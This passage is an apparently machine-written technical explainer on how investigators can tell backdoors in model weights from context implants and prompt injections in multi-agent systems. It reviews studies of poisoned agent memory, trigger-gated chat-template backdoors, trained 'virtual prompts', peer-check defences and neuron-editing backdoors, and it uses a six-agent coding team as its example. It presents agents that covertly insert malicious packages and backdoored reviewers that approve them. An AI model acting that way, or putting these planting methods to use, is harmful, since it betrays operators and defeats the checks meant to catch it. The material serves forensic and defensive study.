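# Telling backdoors in model weights from prompt attacks when some or all agents in a system misbehave

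## Background: agents, weights, prompts and triggers

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and otherwise leaves it working normally. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A prompt attack can cause the same misbehaviour without changing the weights, through text that the model reads while it works. The two can look identical from the outside. In either case, an AI agent might delete a directory or publish the wrong package, and the log would show an ordinary task followed by a bad command. However, they need very different repairs. Diagnosis is harder when several agents work together, because some may share the same weights and most read one another's output.

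### What an agent is made of

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes this as y = LM(c), where c is the context and y is the output. Training or editing sets the weights, and the weights determine the function LM. The context is all the text the model reads in one call: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, documents, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents. The model keeps nothing between calls, so if an agent seems to remember last week's conversation, software has put a record of it back into the context.

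That software is the harness. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists its parts: a loop that calls the model repeatedly, tools such as file editing and a command line, permissions that limit what the agent may do without human approval, and a component that selects what goes into the context. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats selecting the context as the purpose of all the other parts. This is probably the most useful view for an investigator, because the harness determines what was in the model's context when it acted. The harness is distinct from the environment, which is the setting the agent works in, such as a repository, website or database. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) makes the same distinction.

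An agent is a model running inside a harness. At each step the model produces some reasoning and an action, the harness carries out the action, and the result goes into the next context. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, put the loop into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(a_i)$$

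Here θ stands for the weights, q for the user's request, a_i for the reasoning and action at step i, and o_i for the observation that the environment O returns. Everything to the right of the bar is context, and in a deployed system the harness adds a system prompt and memory there too. A malicious rule can be in θ or in the context. The log records the action, which depends on both the weights and the context. The sign ~ means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same weights and context can lead to different actions on different runs. A single replay of an incident is therefore weak evidence.

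The harness can substantially change how well an agent performs. Pan and colleagues tested one harness design for command-line tasks in two forms. It scored 36.0% on the benchmark as its original program code and 57.3% as plain-language instructions to a general coding agent. If an investigator swaps the model and the harness changes too, they therefore cannot tell which change made the difference. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train leading models using specific harnesses, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

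A multi-agent system has several such agents, and its harness also routes messages between them, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as one of a harness's basic functions. One agent's output becomes part of another's context. In the multi-agent set-up described in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), only one agent deals with the user and outside sources, and the others work entirely from what it passes on. Hostile text can therefore reach an agent that never opened the document it came from.

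### Backdoors and prompt injections

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that causes a model to perform a behaviour of the attacker's choosing in response to inputs with a particular "backdoor pattern", which most researchers call the trigger. Poisoning means interference during training, either through the training data or through the model itself. For someone investigating an incident, where a malicious rule ended up matters more than how it got there, so "model-level backdoor" covers any conditional malicious rule in the weights.

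A trigger is any feature of the input or situation that switches the behaviour on. Formally, it is a test P that returns 1 for inputs with the feature and 0 for the rest. An input is clean if P returns 0. The test can be as simple as "contains this word", but it can also be more complex.

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attack is possible because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. In an indirect one, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a web page or document, and the user is often the victim. In one example from the taxonomy, injected text makes a model built into an email program forward some of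 the user's mail to the attacker.

The taxonomy also sorts attackers by the access they have. Planting a backdoor in the weights requires control of the training data or the model's parameters, while an injection requires only querying the model or altering a resource it uses. An investigator can therefore look for evidence of a backdoor in the history of the model file, and for evidence of an injection in the record of what the agent read.

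The two NIST definitions do not separate out a case that falls between these. Suppose somebody adds a line to an agent's system prompt or long-term memory telling it to do something harmful whenever a certain project name comes up. The agent behaves normally until the name appears, as a backdoored agent would, but its weights are clean. The added line is a context implant, meaning a conditional malicious instruction that is stored outside the weights and included in the model's input over repeated calls. Prompt-level attacks consist of context implants and prompt injections.

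The literature does not use these names consistently. Lupinacci and colleagues write that backdoor attacks on agents are "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". They use "RAG backdoor" for malicious text in a database used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an agent looks up documents and adds them to its context. As they note, such an attack needs no access to weights or training data, so it is a prompt-level attack despite its name. A reader who sees the word "backdoor" in an incident report or a paper should check what the attacker changed before drawing conclusions about the model.

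### From stop signs to shopping agents

The idea began with image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it scores well on a private set of test images. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to misread any image with a single bright pixel in one corner. On clean images, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, which was right 99.5% of the time, so it would have passed the customer's test. They then built a detector for US traffic signs that read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present. It also misread a real stop sign near their office that had a yellow Post-it note on it. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor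 and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored versions. But in the version triggered by a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3% without the backdoor. A customer who checked each class separately would have had a fair chance of noticing that loss.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, extended the threat to language models that users download and then fine-tune, meaning train further for their own task. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on film reviews. Models poisoned with the paper's methods still labelled at least 99.8% of negative sentences as positive when a rare string of letters was present, while accuracy on clean sentences stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 92.9%. In 2024 several groups turned to agents. Wang, Xue and colleagues, in *BadAgent*, distinguished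 an active trigger, which the attacker types into the agent's input, from a passive one, which appears in the environment, for instance on a web page. Across three tasks and three small open models, the backdoored agents carried out the planted action in 85% to 100% of triggered trials and in none of the clean ones. On clean inputs, the share of correct steps dropped from 100% to 86.4% in one web-shopping case and rose in other cases, which Wang and colleagues put down to possible random variation.

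Yang and colleagues studied where a trigger and its effect can occur in an agent's loop. They fine-tuned a shopping agent, built on a small open model from 2023, in two ways. In what they call a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request (q in the formula above). When someone asks for sneakers, the agent adds "Adidas" to its first search and considers nothing else. In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in something the agent observes while working (some o_i). The agent searches normally, but if Adidas shoes appear among the results, it buys them even when another product would suit the user better.

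They also built a Thought-Attack, which affects only the agent's intermediate steps. When asked to translate a text, the agent calls a translation tool chosen by the attacker and still returns a correct translation. Anyone who checks only the final answer will find nothing wrong, although the attacker may have received a copy of the text.

The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered trials in which the targeted agent does what the attacker wants, reached 100% for the Query-Attack and 78% for the Observation-Attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that a trigger in an observation is harder for a model to learn. An agent with no backdoor also showed the "attack" behaviour in 7% to 9% of the observation trials, presumably because it sometimes chose Adidas for ordinary reasons. Without that baseline, a few suspicious purchases could be mistaken for proof of a backdoor. On shopping requests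 unrelated to sneakers, both backdoored agents scored slightly above the original clean one. On sneaker requests, the Observation-Attack agent still completed 89% of tasks, but its average reward, which measures how well the purchase fits the request, fell from about 64 to 40.

These were modest models on narrow tasks, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. The point about triggers carries over better. According to the NIST glossary, a trojan, its near-synonym for a backdoor, needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation, or users will grow suspicious. Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings for this reason, and because further training tends to overwrite a rule tied to a common word. But the trigger "sneakers" is an ordinary word in a shop. Yang and colleagues argue that agents make common triggers attractive to an attacker, since ordinary customers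 then set off the backdoor without knowing it. An investigator who looks only for strange strings in the logs would miss this kind of backdoor.

### A harmful action and a team of six

A software company might run a team of six agents. Four use a fine-tuned model that the company downloaded. The other two use the reference model, a trusted version of the same model without the extra training.

| Agent | Job | Weights |
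|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads each ticket and divides up the work | Reference model |
| Coder A | Writes code | Downloaded model |
| Coder B | Writes code | Downloaded model |
| Tester | Writes and runs tests | Downloaded model |
| Reviewer | Reads each change and approves or rejects it | Downloaded model |
| Release agent | Merges approved changes and publishes them | Reference model |

The arrangement is plausible because training a specialised agent is expensive. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) note that the cost often leads users to take one off the shelf, which can introduce a backdoor. Further training by the company may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through users' fine-tuning and even through additional safety training.

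A release includes a software package that no one requested in a ticket, and the package turns out to be malicious. Coder A added it, the tester passed it, the reviewer approved it and the release agent published it.

If the downloaded weights contain a backdoor, and something in the ticket triggered it, then all four agents that run those weights have the backdoor, and the company has to replace the model in each of them. Deleting memories and tightening prompts won't remove it. If coder A instead opened a web page with an injected instruction, the weights are not the cause, and the repair is to block the page, restrict what a coder may install and find out which other agents received the text. A new model might well read the same page and do the same thing. If the instruction was implanted in coder A's memory, replacing the model will leave the company believing it has fixed the problem,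 while the harness includes the old note in the new model's prompt at the next call. It may also be that nobody attacked the team's weights or prompts, and a coder mistook one package name for another.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in April 2026 that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a well-trained model can still be exploited through the other three. A backdoor can also be mistaken for an injection. Suppose the company finds odd text on a page that coder A had opened. The text looks like an injection that gave coder A an instruction, but it may be a passive trigger, of the kind that Wang and colleagues tested, that activated a rule already in the weights.

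The team's layout also makes the cause harder to identify. The release agent did the visible harm, but it runs trusted weights and may have only published a change that the reviewer had approved. The tester and the reviewer are there to catch the coders' mistakes, yet they run the same downloaded model as the coders, so a single backdoor could corrupt both the work and the checks on it. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes an attack on the checking step, BadJudge, in which a backdoored evaluator inflates the scores of the attacker's candidates. The reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the change looked harmless. Even if the shared model has a backdoor, the four agents that run it would not necessarily all respond. Coder B worked on another part of the same ticket, read different files and added nothing unusual. This fits a backdoor whose trigger never reached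 coder B about as well as it fits a prompt attack from a web page that only coder A opened.

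## Deciding where the malicious rule is stored

Coder B's record fits either explanation because a rule kept in text can produce the same behaviour as one kept in the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes that behaviour as a single formula. With the four inputs x, e, m and h collected into s = (x, e, m, h), it reads:

$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

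The left-hand side is the probability that the deployed system produces a, which can be a piece of text or an action such as a shell command. As before, θ is the weights, and x is the current conversational input, which for coder A would be its part of the ticket. The symbol e covers the environment as the agent encounters it, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions, and m covers persistent memory and configuration. The symbol h covers the harness's current state and its policy on matters such as tools and permissions. T is the trigger test, written P earlier. When T returns 1, the system follows a malicious policy, p_mal, and otherwise it follows a benign one.

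Because T depends on four things, a trigger can be more than a phrase. Matsuoka's examples include two or three ordinary terms occurring together, a date, a particular tool or set of permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns. A coding agent's rule might apply only when the harness lets the agent install packages. Testing the same model in a chat window changes h, so the tester may never see the rule operate.

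The formula leaves open where the rule is. Suppose the rule r is to add a certain package whenever a ticket mentions a certain customer. An attacker could train r into the reference weights θ₀, producing new weights θ₁, and leave the memory alone. Or the attacker could leave θ₀ alone and write r into memory, so that m becomes m + r. If both attempts work, then

$$p_{\theta_1}(a \mid x, e, m, h) \approx p_{\theta_0}(a \mid x, e, m + r, h)$$

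for tickets that mention the customer and for tickets that don't. The rule could equally be in h, as a line in the system prompt, or in e, as a tool description that the harness loads every time. An investigator who only watches the agent can't tell which side of this equation they are looking at. To separate the cases, they have to change one term and hold the others fixed.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, built two versions of the same backdoor. A style of writing, such as biblical English, triggered an extra line in the reply that sent readers to a website. One version put the rule in a hidden system prompt, and the other trained it into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They tested both on customer-support tickets with Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Biblical-style tickets produced the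 planted line in 31.5% of trials with the prompt and 97.0% with the adapter. The false trigger rates were 0% with the prompt and 1.5% with the adapter.

A high success rate is weak evidence of whether the rule is in the weights or the prompt. The prompt version reached 90.0% on GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger model's better understanding of text. Today's models follow instructions better still, so a rule in the prompt may trigger just as reliably in them.

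### Where a rule can be kept

Matsuoka lists the places where someone can introduce dormant or hostile behaviour. They include the weights and any adapter loaded with them, as well as several places that can hold a context implant: memory, document stores, startup prompts, tool descriptions, add-on skills and text stored in the model file. A single email or web page can carry a prompt injection. The list also includes executable code in a model or agent package, which is ordinary malware. An investigator should rule this out separately because it can run while the file loads, before the model produces any output.

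*BackdoorAgent* (2026) classifies attacks by whether they enter at the planning, memory or tool-use stage of an agent's work. This helps to find the affected component but does not show where the malicious rule is stored, because a corrupted plan could come from either the weights or the prompt.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the access each requires. The table below combines that comparison with Matsuoka's account of how long each kind of attack lasts and how to reset it.

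| | Model-level backdoor | Context implant | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write it | Anyone who trains, fine-tunes, merges or edits the model, or who contaminates its training data | Anyone who can change the system prompt, chat template, memory, document store or add-ons | Anyone whose text the agent reads, including users, strangers and other agents |
| When | Before the harness loads the model | Before or after deployment | During the task, or just before it |
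| Must the triggering text contain the instruction? | No | No, the instruction is already in the implant | Yes |
| How long it lasts | As long as the weights are in use, often through further training | As long as the store keeps it and the harness supplies it | Until the context ends, unless something saves it |
| What removes it | Replacing the weights and any models derived from them | Restoring the prompt or template, or rebuilding the store from trusted records | Clearing the context and quarantining the source |
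| What evidence it leaves | Changed weights, a doubtful training history, and no instruction in the full context | The instruction in a stored file and in the full context of triggered calls | The instruction in the record of what the agent read |

The ticket that triggers a backdoor or a context implant can itself be harmless, so an ordinary-looking ticket logged just before the harmful action doesn't rule out a context implant. It doesn't rule out a prompt injection either, unless the log also covers everything else the agent read.

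Part of the evidence for a backdoor in the model's weights is that no malicious instruction appears in its input, so the strength of that evidence depends on how complete the logs are. Many logs keep the user's messages but omit the system prompt or the retrieved documents, and finding no instruction in such a log is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

### A chat template inside the model file

A chat template is a small program that converts a structured conversation into a single string in the format the model was trained on. It runs every time the model is called. In GGUF, a common file format for open models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets both.

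Fogel and colleagues changed only the template. In slightly altered notation, the original file is a pair (θ, K), where K is the template, and the attacker publishes (θ, K′). For a conversation c,

$$K'(c) = \begin{cases} r + K(c) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase} \\ K(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The instruction r goes at the start of the text, before the operator's system prompt. Without the trigger, the model receives the same string it would from the original template.

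They tested eighteen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, under four conditions: the original or altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template and the trigger phrase were both present. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points on average. In another experiment, the instruction was to include an attacker's web address. No model did so in the other three conditions. With the altered template and the trigger phrase together, models included an address in plain view 90% of the time on average.

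The same attack worked on agents, though its success varied more between models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 60.9% and 68.9% of triggered episodes, and a third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19.2%. Without the trigger, the rate never rose above 0.8%. In every episode where the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded, the model's written reasoning referred to the planted instruction. An investigator can therefore look for reasoning that refers to an instruction missing from the log.

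Fogel and colleagues also altered the template of a model running in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. They ran five trials with the trigger and five without. When the developer asked for the code to be made ready with the phrase "make it production ready", the agent did the requested work and added the attacker's script to the web page, but did not mention the script in its explanation. The files from the trials without the trigger contained nothing unusual.

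The weights are clean here, so this is a context implant. It still behaves much like a model-level backdoor, because it arrives with the download, survives restarts and reaches every agent that loads the file. In the team of six, the four agents on the downloaded model would have it, and the planner and release agent would not. If the company replaced the whole file with the reference model, the misbehavior would stop, and the company might wrongly blame the weights. To tell whether the weights or the template was responsible, it would have to run the downloaded weights with a trusted template.

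The harness's log can also miss the planted instruction, because the template often runs in the inference engine (the software that loads and runs the model) after the harness has sent its messages. The instruction may then appear only in the final string that the model receives, and the logged messages would look clean.

A template is readable text, which makes this implant easier to find than a change among billions of weights. Fogel and colleagues wrote a tool that compares a downloaded template with the one the original provider published, so an added block shows up as extra lines. Organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so someone still has to read the differences and decide what they do. Automatic scanning can't yet replace this review. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, its security scans raised no flags.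 Those scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a second attack of this type, which inserts its instruction into the system prompt.

### Poisoned memory

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) put the rule in an agent's memory. The agents they attacked keep records of past tasks, each pairing a request with its solution. When a new request q arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the harness retrieves the K records whose embeddings are most similar. The model then treats them as worked examples:

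$$a = \text{LLM}(q, \mathcal{E}_K(q, D))$$

Here D is the store of records and $\mathcal{E}_K(q, D)$ is the set of records that the search returns. The attacker adds a few records in which an ordinary request with the trigger inserted leads to a harmful solution. The attacker also chooses the trigger so that any request containing it is embedded close to the poisoned records and far from the rest.

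Much of the trigger's effect therefore comes from changing which records the search retrieves. A clean request usually retrieves clean records, so the context contains no trace of the attack. A malicious system prompt, by contrast, is present in every call, and the model itself has to determine whether the condition holds. If an investigator gives the same model the triggered request without the retrieved records, a memory attack will probably disappear, and the model will correctly appear to have no backdoor.

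The reported success rate needs some care. The paper's abstract gives an average above 80% across agents for driving, question answering and health records. The detailed results are more modest:

- In 81.2% of triggered trials, every retrieved record was a poisoned one.
- Where that happened, the agent produced the target action 59.4% of the time.
- The final harmful effect occurred in 62.6% of triggered trials.
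- Accuracy on clean requests fell by an average of 0.74%.

The first two figures multiply to about 48%, less than 62.6%, so some of the harmful effects must have had another cause, perhaps retrievals in which only some of the records were poisoned, or ordinary mistakes. In one configuration of the health-records agent, the target action followed successful retrieval only 7.7% of the time, yet the final effect occurred in 68.9% of trials. Without any attack, that agent got only 32.8% of its tasks right. Chen and colleagues give no final-effect rate for unattacked agents, so it is hard to know how much of the 62.6% the poison caused.

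An attacker may not even need direct access to the store. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this type of attack, the hostile text arrives in a tool result. After session t, the harness updates memory from the record of that session, τ_t:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The hostile text is part of τ_t, so the update can save it and later sessions can retrieve it. The system prompt and the users' requests don't change. The text is a prompt injection during the first session and a context implant once the harness has saved it. Matsuoka likewise treats a malicious example in one finite context as transient, and as durable once something stores, summarises or reloads it.

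One person's text can therefore plant the rule weeks before another person's text triggers it. If coder A had picked up its instruction this way, the log of the bad release would include the retrieved note but perhaps not the web page it came from. Deleting the note would help only until coder A read the page again.

### A hidden prompt trained into the weights

Virtual Prompt Injection has a misleading name, because its rule is in the weights. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to respond as if someone had added an instruction p to the user's request whenever the request concerned a chosen topic:

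$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign ⊕ means joining two pieces of text, and X_t is the set of requests on the chosen topic. The training data contained answers that another model had written with the instruction p in its prompt, but not p itself. The trained model learns the effect of p without seeing it, and p is not in the context when someone later uses the model. Yan and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might prefer this to a real hidden prompt, which could leak or turn up in a review of the logs.

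Researchers poisoned 1% of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to make it follow a "virtual prompt", an instruction that does not appear in its input. One virtual prompt was to use a more negative tone about Joe Biden. The clean model answered 0% of questions about him negatively, while the poisoned model answered 44.5% negatively. Adding the same prompt openly to the clean model's input raised its share to only 11.0%. The stronger model that had written the poisoned answers reached 44.0% with the open prompt, so the poisoned Alpaca was about as negative as the stronger model was when prompted.

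A second virtual prompt was an instruction to add a harmless extra line to Python programs. The poisoned model added the line to 39.6% of programs. When the instruction was written openly in the prompt, the clean model added it to 6.1% and the stronger model to 95.7%. The poisoned model also added the line to 3.0% of Java programs, although the intended trigger did not include Java.

Normal behaviour hardly changed. The Biden model's average quality rating on general requests went from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10, but on questions about Biden it fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The stronger model's rating fell by about as much when it followed the open prompt, so the slanted content probably explains the loss.

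Although the trained rule imitates a prompt, prompting didn't remove it. When Yan and colleagues added an instruction to answer accurately and without bias, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers stayed almost as slanted as before. On a poisoned version of GPT-3.5, the instruction cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. Filtering out low-quality examples before training worked much better in most cases. An investigator who changes the system prompt and sees some improvement therefore can't conclude that the rule was in the prompt.

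### PeerGuard and the meaning of "model-level"

Fan and Li (2025), in *PeerGuard*, studied backdoors in teams of agents and proposed a defence in which the agents check one another's reasoning. In their experiments, they planted the malicious rule in the system prompt for GPT-4o and in the user prompt for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, although they say they investigate model-level backdoors, which embed malicious behaviour directly in one or more agents. The attacker in their threat model has no access to the training data, the training process or the model's parameters.

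In this scenario, a company buys prompt-writing or integration services from a dishonest supplier, which inserts the malicious rule into the agents' input. If the supplier inserts it into every call, this is a context implant.

The planted text instructed the agent to choose option C for any multiple-choice question containing a rare string, to answer other questions normally, and to hide the rule if asked. Fan and Li used four sets of questions on general knowledge, common sense and science. For the triggered trials, they used questions whose correct answer was not C. GPT-4o agents chose C in 91.9% to 99.5% of these trials, and Llama 3 agents in 92.3% to 96.1%.

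On clean questions, the poisoned agents' error rates ranged from 1.6% to 8.9% for GPT-4o and from 1.9% to 11.6% for Llama 3. Fan and Li don't report the error rates of unpoisoned agents on the same questions, so we can't tell how much the implant reduced accuracy. They describe the poisoned agents' performance as normal, and it may well be, since capable models also get some of these questions wrong.

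The defence works in a debate between two agents. Each agent answers the question using a template that makes it write out its reasoning, then checks the other's response for a contradiction between the reasoning and the final answer. In one example, both agents correctly reasoned that gravity, option A, keeps the planets in orbit, but then answered C. Each noticed the contradiction in the other's response despite having made the same mistake.

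Fan and Li tested three settings: both agents poisoned, one poisoned, and neither poisoned. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the four sets of questions.

| Setting and agent under inspection | GPT-4o: triggered answers caught | GPT-4o: clean answers wrongly flagged | Llama 3: triggered answers caught | Llama 3: clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisoned, either agent | 76.9–94.9% | 2.1–8.4% | 78.0–96.8% | 0.5–7.6% |
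| One poisoned, the poisoned agent | 79.7–94.9% | 1.3–6.1% | 84.8–96.0% | 1.3–4.2% |
| One poisoned, the clean agent | Not applicable | 0.5–5.3% | Not applicable | 0.5–3.1% |
| Neither poisoned, either agent | Not applicable | 1.3–4.8% | Not applicable | 0.5–7.0% |

The reasoning template made a large difference. When the agents were instead only told to think step by step, they caught 39% to 77% of triggered answers. With automatically generated examples of reasoning, they caught 12% to 49%. Fan and Li also tested the defence in AutoGen and CAMEL, two other frameworks for pairs of agents, where it caught more than 70% of triggered answers with both agents poisoned. They left teams of more than two agents for future work.

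These results are good against an implanted prompt, but it isn't clear that they would carry over to a rule in the weights. Fan and Li argue that a backdoor creates a shortcut from the trigger to the answer, which bypasses the reasoning and leaves a contradiction behind. In their experiments, the weights contained no such shortcut. The agent in the gravity example worked out the right option and then gave the letter its prompt specified. But in *OPBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that fits the harmful response. In such models, there may be no contradiction for a peer to catch.

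Some evidence points in the other direction. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports that models trained on poisoned reasoning often produced answers that did not follow from that reasoning. But in that study the reasoning was corrupt and the answer usually clean, the reverse of the gravity example. PeerGuard's detection rate for a trained rule could be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

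The setting with two poisoned agents also leaves open whether agents in the team of six could check each other. The two agents could still inspect each other because the planted rule concerned only how to answer multiple-choice questions. A backdoor shared by the coder and reviewer could corrupt the reviewer's check too. A coder's work also has no single lettered answer to compare with the reasoning, so a contradiction is harder to define.

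A closer test of model-level backdoors would resemble the set-up in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (Xiao, Feng and Zhang, 2026). They fine-tuned a model to contain the malicious rule, used it for selected agents and left the others on the original version. An investigator could run the same agent on each set of weights with an identical prompt and see whether its peers still caught it.

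## Why a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger

A malicious line in a system prompt states the condition that triggers it, and a capable model can simply follow it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights similarly, as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Adding a backdoor changes weights that also produce the model's ordinary outputs, but it usually does too little damage to the model's other work to give the backdoor away.

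### Two aims in one training objective

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as the sum of two losses. In shorter notation, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

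$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{trig}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average loss on clean inputs x_c, measured against their ordinary answers. The attacker includes it to train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The second term, weighted by λ, is the average loss on triggered inputs x_b, measured against the attacker's answers. An attacker who only adds examples to someone else's training data doesn't choose λ, but the proportion of poisoned to clean examples has a similar effect.

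Whether the two losses conflict depends on whether the model can tell x_b from x_c. Suppose it can't, perhaps because the trigger is a character that the software deletes before the model reads the text. The model must then give the malicious answer with the same probability p in both cases. With equal numbers of clean and triggered examples, the loss is

$$-\ln(1-p) - \lambda \ln p,$$

which is lowest at p = λ/(1+λ). If λ is 1, the model misbehaves on half of all inputs, and the first person to test it will notice.

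If the model can detect the trigger, it can have one probability for clean inputs, p_c, and another for triggered ones, p_b. The loss becomes

$$-\ln(1-p_c) - \lambda \ln p_b.$$

Training can now move p_c towards 0 and p_b towards 1 at the same time, so both losses can come close to zero whatever the value of λ.

There is good evidence that backdoored models separate inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The models' internal features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch, so detecting the trigger and changing the output can be separate steps.

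Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that control the behaviour. They compared clean and backdoored versions of the open model Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts, then turned individual features down or up. In a model trained to misjudge the sentiment of a text, turning one feature down cut the attack success rate by 96%, and turning another up produced the planted behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. The model could therefore misbehave without the trigger, but on clean inputs the relevant feature was normally too weak to cause it. The effects were smaller for a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly, where none of the five features they tested cut the attack success rate by more than 42%.

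*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports a related separation between the trigger and the rest of the prompt. It appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on one part of a text while processing another. In a Llama-3.1-8B backdoored to produce a fixed sentence whenever its trigger was present, the trigger's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. The separation was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code, presumably because that model still had to use the request to decide what code to write. Many harmful agent actions also have to fit the task, so they may resemble the insecure code more than the fixed sentence.

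### A numerical example of a gate

Many current models contain gated layers, in which a neuron's effect on the output depends on a score z. The score measures how closely the current input matches the pattern to which the neuron responds. A common gate function is

$$\text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large.

Suppose that a coding agent is choosing between an ordinary command and a harmful one. The model gives each a raw score, which it then converts into a probability, and the ordinary command leads by 6 points. A backdoored neuron adds 2 × silu(z) to the harmful command's score. The probability of the harmful command is then

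$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,6-2\,\text{silu}(z)}}.$$

| Trigger score z | Gate output | Points added to the harmful command | Probability of the harmful command |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.0005 | −0.0009 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 8% |
| 4 | 3.93 | 7.86 | 86% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 20.00 | over 99.99% |

Without the neuron, the probability would also be 0.25%. The threshold here is a score of about 3.1, where the two commands become equally likely. Far below it, even large changes in the score barely affect the output, so the model treats clean tickets scoring −10 and −20 almost exactly as an unmodified model would. As the score rises above the threshold, the neuron's contribution soon outweighs everything else.

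A benchmark of clean questions therefore tests the model with the gate closed, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help much. The example is much simpler than a real backdoor, which may involve many neurons in several layers. A real command also has several tokens, which the model must produce in the right order.

### Reusing neurons that ordinary text rarely activates

An attacker who can change the weights file can add a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft researchers showed this in November 2026 with Lazarus, a method that changes a few neurons directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.5, discovered the main idea in February 2026.

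The method edits dormant neurons, which have little effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text, so an attacker can give them a new function without losing much of the old one. Roughly, each edited neuron has a gate that opens when the trigger is present, and the neuron then adds one token of the attacker's command. A short command therefore needs only a few neurons.

Large models have plenty of dormant neurons. When Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 of them in each of two models, the average change in the models' predictions, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, stayed below 0.001. They also proved a bound on the side effects. If switching off the chosen neurons causes an average divergence of at most κ, some edit exists that produces the command while changing predictions on the covered clean inputs by an average of at most

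$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon,$$

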